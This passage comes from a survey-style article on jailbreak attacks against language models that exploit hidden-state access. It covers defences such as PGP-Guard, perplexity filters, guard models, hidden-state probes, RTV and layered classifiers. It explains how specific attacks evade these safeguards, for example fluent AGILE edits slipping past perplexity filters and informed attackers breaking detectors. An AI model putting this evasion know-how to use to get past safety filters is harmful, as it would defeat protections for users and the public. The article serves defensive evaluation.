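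These results assume that the provider isn't trying to disguise the model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes identification from text alone as less reliable than methods that inspect the model's internals. AdaptPrint addresses a slightly different problem, naming the model behind a service. It chose correctly from 27 candidates 80.6% of the time, and the right model was among its top five guesses 92.1% of the time. Five guesses would often be enough for an attacker, who could prepare prompts on all five models in private.

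### PGP-Guard

Tan and colleagues also propose a defence, PGP-Guard, which the company applies to the public model before fine-tuning it. PGP-Guard secretly rearranges and rescales some of the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged. For example, attention scores depend on the dot product of two vectors, q and k. If a diagonal matrix A rescales one and its inverse rescales the other, then

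(Aq) · (A⁻¹k) = q · k,

so the score stays the same. The company then fine-tunes the altered model and keeps the changes secret.

PGP-Guard reduced PGP's average success rate from 63–89% to 16–34%. The six existing defences in the same comparison all left it at 47% or higher on every base model.

It is hard to explain why PGP-Guard works so well. Before fine-tuning, the protected model has the same hidden states as the public one at the layers that PGP reads, apart from rounding errors. Tang and colleagues prove that rearranging weights as PGP-Guard does leaves the output of every layer unchanged, and the equation above shows the same for its rescaling. This conflicts with Tan and colleagues' explanation that PGP-Guard gives the private model a different internal representation from the public one.

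Any protection must come from what happens during fine-tuning. Rescaling probably matters more than rearranging, because the same size of training step affects a weight differently once that weight has been made larger or smaller. Fine-tuning could then leave the protected model further from the base model, or in a different place. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their results don't show which of the two changes provides the protection.

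PGP-Guard caused little measured loss of usefulness, but the detailed results cover only Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 28.3% without PGP-Guard and 29.3% with it. The share of answers with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming task and from 100% to 96.1% on another. Code with valid syntax can still give the wrong result, so the programming tests could miss a loss of ability.

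Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the protected weights could work out an approximation of the secret changes. An attacker without those weights can only guess. The researchers simulated this with ten random guesses for each of three bases, and each guess took about 12 GPU-hours. The best guesses gave success rates of 22 to 38%, depending on the target. They did not report how PGP-Guard performs when the attacker can also learn from the product's replies.

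### Would the attack work on real products?

No one appears to have published an independent replication of Tan and colleagues' results. Their tests also differ from real deployments. The newest base models they used date from 2024, and none had more than 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current open-weight models.

The attacker's fine-tunes were also unusually similar to the targets, because the researchers used the same training recipe for both. They trained each model once on a public dataset of 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Changing the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the format of the examples made little difference on Llama 2 7B. But all of this fine-tuning was light compared with Code Llama's, which used hundreds of billions of tokens.

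Heavier fine-tuning could make attacks developed on the base model less effective. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers to waste the provider's computing power. The prompts transferred poorly even within a model family, but well between models fine-tuned on the same answers from DeepSeek-R1, including models with different bases. For this attack, shared fine-tuning data mattered more than a shared base. This may not hold for jailbreaks, since training on long chains of reasoning obviously affects answer length. If it does, a company's private data would offer some protection, because the attacker couldn't copy it.

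The tests also left out the moderation systems that many products use to check prompts and answers. The only input filter that Tan and colleagues tried screened for unnatural text, and it stopped none of PGP's prompts. A classifier for harmful content might have stopped some, particularly if it checked the model's answers.

Finally, the test prompts asked for general harmful content, which an attacker could get more easily by downloading the public base model and removing its refusals. The attack is more worrying when a private model has something the base model lacks, such as specialist knowledge, confidential training data or access to a company's tools. Tan and colleagues did not test whether PGP could exploit any of these.

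## Which defences hold when the attacker has seen inside?

On a hosted service, classifiers that check the model's answer together with the prompt have the best measured results. Filters for unnatural text stop guided suffixes but hardly affect fluent guided prompts. Detectors that read hidden states need little compute and are accurate on familiar attacks, but several failed against attackers who knew about them. None of these defences protects downloaded weights, because whoever runs the model can switch off any defence outside it.

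### Filters for unnatural text, and paraphrasing

A common filter uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a prompt the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A text has a perplexity of 10 if each of its tokens has a probability of 1 in 10, and 1,000 if each has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, which should catch the random-looking strings that GCG produces.

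A paraphrasing defence uses a second language model to rewrite every prompt before it reaches the main model. The aim is to break the attack while keeping the prompt's meaning.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues tried both defences on the prompts they had prepared for 100 requests to Llama 2 7B.

| Success rate (%) | No defence | Perplexity filter | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 40 | 1 | 1 |
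| Guided GCG | 75 | 2 | 5 |
| AutoDAN | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Guided AutoDAN | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The filter rejected 98 of the 100 guided GCG prompts and none of the AutoDAN prompts, which consist of readable sentences. Hidden-state guidance made almost no difference to either result.

Paraphrasing worked against both attacks, but the reason is less clear. Lin and colleagues attribute it to a change in the dimensions that carry harmfulness, which fits guided GCG better than guided AutoDAN. Among the guided GCG prompts that paraphrasing broke, the difference between the original and paraphrased versions accounted for 54% of the variation in those dimensions and 12% in the others. For guided AutoDAN, the figures were 4% and 13%, so the harmfulness dimensions changed less than the others. The AutoDAN figures come from only about a dozen prompts, but they suggest that paraphrasing can break a jailbreak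 without reversing its effect on the harmfulness signal.

### Why AGILE gets past the filter

Wang and colleagues tested AGILE's prompts against three defences: a perplexity filter, Llama Guard and SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding adjusts the probability of each token as the model generates its answer, using the predictions of a second model trained on harmful requests paired with refusals.

| Success rate (%) | No defence | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard | SafeDecoding |
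|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76 | 73 | 59 | 35.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77 | 74 | 60 | 60 |

The perplexity filter lowered AGILE's success rate by only 3 points, compared with 73 for guided GCG. Perplexity is an average over the whole prompt, and AGILE makes a few small edits to a long, fluent request, so the average barely rises. Guided GCG also used hidden states, but its search was free to produce gibberish.

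Llama Guard did better because it classifies prompts by their content rather than how natural they look, but it still missed most of the successful attacks.

SafeDecoding more than halved AGILE's success on Llama 3 8B, but did no better than Llama Guard on Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues suggest that it disrupts the effect of the guided edits on the model's internal states. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of AGILE's success comes from the fictional rewriting, so disrupting the edits alone would remove less than half of it. A simpler possibility is that SafeDecoding makes refusal more likely regardless of how the prompt affects those states, and that this worked better on Llama 3 8B than on Llama 2 7B.

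Wang and colleagues prepared all these prompts on Llama 3 8B without adapting them to any of the defences. An attacker who knew which defence was in place might do better.

### Guard models that read the answer

A guard model is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Checking only the prompt saves compute, because the service can reject a request before the main model runs, but a disguised request may look harmless until the model answers it. Cai and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 when it was given only the prompts. Checking the answer too gives the guard more evidence, but the service has to generate the answer first.

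Cai and colleagues propose a compromise in which very small models, with 125 million to 1 billion parameters, draft answers to each prompt and the guard reads the drafts. This relies on transfer, since a prompt that jailbreaks the large model will often jailbreak at least some of the small ones. The method reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with checking the prompt alone, and by 17.4% compared with checking the real answer. These reductions varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 and 45 points respectively. The method took 97% less time than waiting for the real answer.

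*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced two classifiers, one that checked only prompts and one that checked only answers, with a classifier that reads each answer in the context of the prompt, as the model writes it. Attackers had got past the earlier system by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model answer in disguised language. These attacks made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but scored 32.3% and 49.0% under two of them. Because those two scores differed so widely, the researchers worried that someone might find a disguise that lowers performance even less.

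### Detectors that read hidden states

An operator can see the hidden states of its own model, so it can use the same signal as the attacker. The simplest detector is a linear probe. It takes the hidden state h at some layer and computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled prompts, and σ squeezes the result into a range from 0 to 1. In *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), for example, the probe flags a prompt if p is at least 0.5.

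Probes take almost no extra compute because the model has already computed h. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

Other detectors compare hidden states with a reference. HiddenDetect measures how closely the last token's hidden states at several layers align with a direction associated with refusal words. JBShield checks for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a known type of jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. It needs examples of each type of jailbreak in advance.

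In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained probes on seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reached up to 99% accuracy. The signal was often still present when the model complied, as in the early experiment on Vicuna. Their full detector, Sentinel, combines several layers and stayed above 94% accuracy under adversarial attacks, while the methods they compared it with dropped by 32%. This result is more reassuring if the attacks targeted Sentinel itself and not only the model behind it.

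Some hidden-state detectors lost much of their accuracy against attackers who knew how the detectors worked, according to both *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) and *Revisiting JBShield*.

### The rebuilt JBShield

After finding that JBShield was one of these, *Revisiting JBShield* proposes a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a prompt's hidden states at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list f of 15 numbers. It then measures how unusual that list is:

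d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here μ is the average list for a set of ordinary prompts and Σ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together, so a rare combination gives a large d. RTV calculates d once against harmless prompts and once against plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt if both values are above a threshold, meaning that it resembles neither group. Plain harmful requests pass, but the model should refuse them anyway. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

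In the first of three tests on Llama 3 8B, the researchers ran RTV on 164 prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield. RTV caught all of them at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts by mistake, and 81% at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Its AUROC was 0.99.

When tested on 50 prompts from each of nine existing attacks, RTV caught every prompt from five of the attacks, but only 88% of GCG prompts, 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR. JBShield scored 98%, 97% and 77% on those three, but it had an advantage because it had been given examples of each.

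Finally, they attacked RTV with full knowledge of its measurements, reference data and threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield, which succeeded on up to 53%. The successes usually came early, so a longer search of the same kind might not find many more.

This is a stricter test than most detectors get, but the informed attackers used suffixes, and RTV is weakest against fluent text. Nobody seems to have tested RTV against an informed attacker who writes fluent prompts, or against AGILE. All the results also come from one model.

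### Stacking several defences

Operators often use several defences at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, using 100 harmful requests and attacks designed with knowledge of each safeguard.

The main attack, a genetic search that produces fluent prompts, succeeded 74% of the time without a defence. A guard model with 8 billion parameters cut this to 3%. Querying the model with several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and taking a vote cut it to 65%. The other five defences made no clear difference. One of them, a hidden-state probe, separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 but blocked none of the prompts prepared against it. Across 800 prompts, most of them prepared against other safeguards or no safeguard, it blocked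 30.

All seven defences together let through 2.3% of attacks, about the same as the guard model alone. The six without the guard model let through 57%, more than the 47% expected from their separate results. The full set also refused 83% of harmless test prompts. This was a hard test because the prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, but a service that refused even half as many would annoy many legitimate users.

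Anthropic's current system also combines a probe with a guard model, and its results are much better. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining them helped because their mistakes were more independent of each other than those of two classifiers.

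Paid testers attacked four versions of the system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
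| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and its one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. The table makes the comparison between systems look more certain than it is. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about four flaws, so finding only one could be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme also broke the third system completely, using automated tools and a lot of effort, although nobody in the programme had.

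Several things could explain why Anthropic's probe seems to do so much better than Alotaibi and Ahmed's. It reads all the layers, had far more training data, and always has a classifier behind it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attackers could also check each prompt against the probe itself, while a customer of Anthropic's API sees neither the probe's score nor the hidden states it reads.

### What a service can withhold

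Hidden information seems to help attackers, so an operator can limit what it reveals. Restricting token probabilities, as OpenAI and Google did in 2024, makes the final hidden state harder to recover. An operator can likewise withhold a detector's confidence scores and return only a refusal, which gives an attacker less information. Nasr and colleagues attacked four prompt-injection detectors with access to these scores, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth.

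Secrecy offers only limited protection, though. In the same study, human attackers with little feedback eventually broke every defence they attacked. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful mainly against unsophisticated attackers.

Features that extract hidden states, such as vLLM's, should stay off on any server the public can reach. An operator that needs hidden states for its own detector can read them inside the server and return only text. For outside testers who need more, RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends giving the least access the work requires, for a limited time. It also warns against letting security concerns block safety testing. No one has measured how many attacks these precautions prevent, but they take little effort.

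Account monitoring is just as hard to evaluate. It should work well against someone who attacks the service by trial and error, since that can take many messages. The red-teamers sent Anthropic's system almost 200,000 to find one serious flaw. Guided text should be harder to catch, because an attacker can test it in private first.

### When the attacker has the weights

Cai and colleagues write that guard models can protect a model even if an attacker has white-box access. This is true only if the attacker studies a copy and then attacks someone else's service. Someone who runs the model can remove the guard, filters, paraphrasing, SafeDecoding and every hidden-state detector. Publishing a detector with the weights would also let attackers study it before attacking a service that uses it.

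The only remaining defences are those the developer built into the weights. One of these, Circuit Breakers, trains the model to divert its hidden states when they start to represent something harmful. Nasr and colleagues broke it on 100% of HarmBench requests using text alone, with a model that learned from the results of its own attempts. A defence that resisted text attacks would still have to withstand refusal removal and fine-tuning, which few defences do.

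A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights on its own server is in a better position, because it can use every defence available to a hosted service. It can also alter the base model before fine-tuning, as PGP-Guard does, so that the public version is less useful to someone attacking the private one.

### What should a robustness test assume?

Researchers disagree about how much a test should let the attacker know. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows everything about a system except the key, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Nasr and colleagues want the same standard for language models, with attackers who adapt to each defence and have plenty of computing power. Their main evidence is that they retested 12 defences and broke most of them with attacks that succeeded over 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to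 keep attackers' success rates near zero.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential paper on image classifiers, sets a lower minimum for the attacker's knowledge and access. It allows a defender to keep some things secret, possibly including the weights, but says the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training method and be able to query it.

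Others argue that tests should match the access real attackers have. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) found several gaps between the attacks researchers study and the way organisations use AI, and repeats an earlier observation that "attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) adds that an attacker who knows everything about a defence may already control the system it protects, and so wouldn't need to evade the defence.

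For language models, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests only single prompts from attackers who see nothing but the replies. It calls this the most useful setting for practical advice, partly because attacks that work with so little access also work with more. But a defence that stops every attacker without inside knowledge may still fail against an attacker who has it.

The network-security argument also applies only partly to chatbots. Anyone can query a chatbot and download a model that resembles it, whereas outsiders usually can't query an intrusion detector and have no close copy to practise on.

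The two sides are answering different questions. Testing with full knowledge shows whether a defence would still work if everything about it became public, while testing with realistic access shows how often attackers would succeed today. Nasr and colleagues report both kinds of result for MELON, a defence against prompt injection. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A company deciding whether to launch a product needs the realistic test, which better estimates what a stranger could do, but it would be unwise to rely on a defence for years without the full-knowledge test.

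Testing with full knowledge doesn't guarantee finding the worst case either. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests let through 3% of prompts from the genetic search, but 19% from a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts using a thirtieth of the search budget. A tester who had run only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the guard.

For guided text jailbreaks, how much a tester should assume the attacker knows depends on how the model is deployed. *AISA* (2026) describes a sensible assumption for closed models, in which the attacker has full access to a similar public model and the provider has full access to its own. A tester would prepare prompts using the public model's hidden states, practise against a home-made copy of the defence, and then try the best prompts on the real service. If the model is a private fine-tune of a public one, the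 tester should assume that the attacker knows more, because the base model's hidden states are probably similar enough that a probe trained on them would approximate the company's own. If the attacker can download the weights, they have full knowledge, and the test should also let them edit the model.
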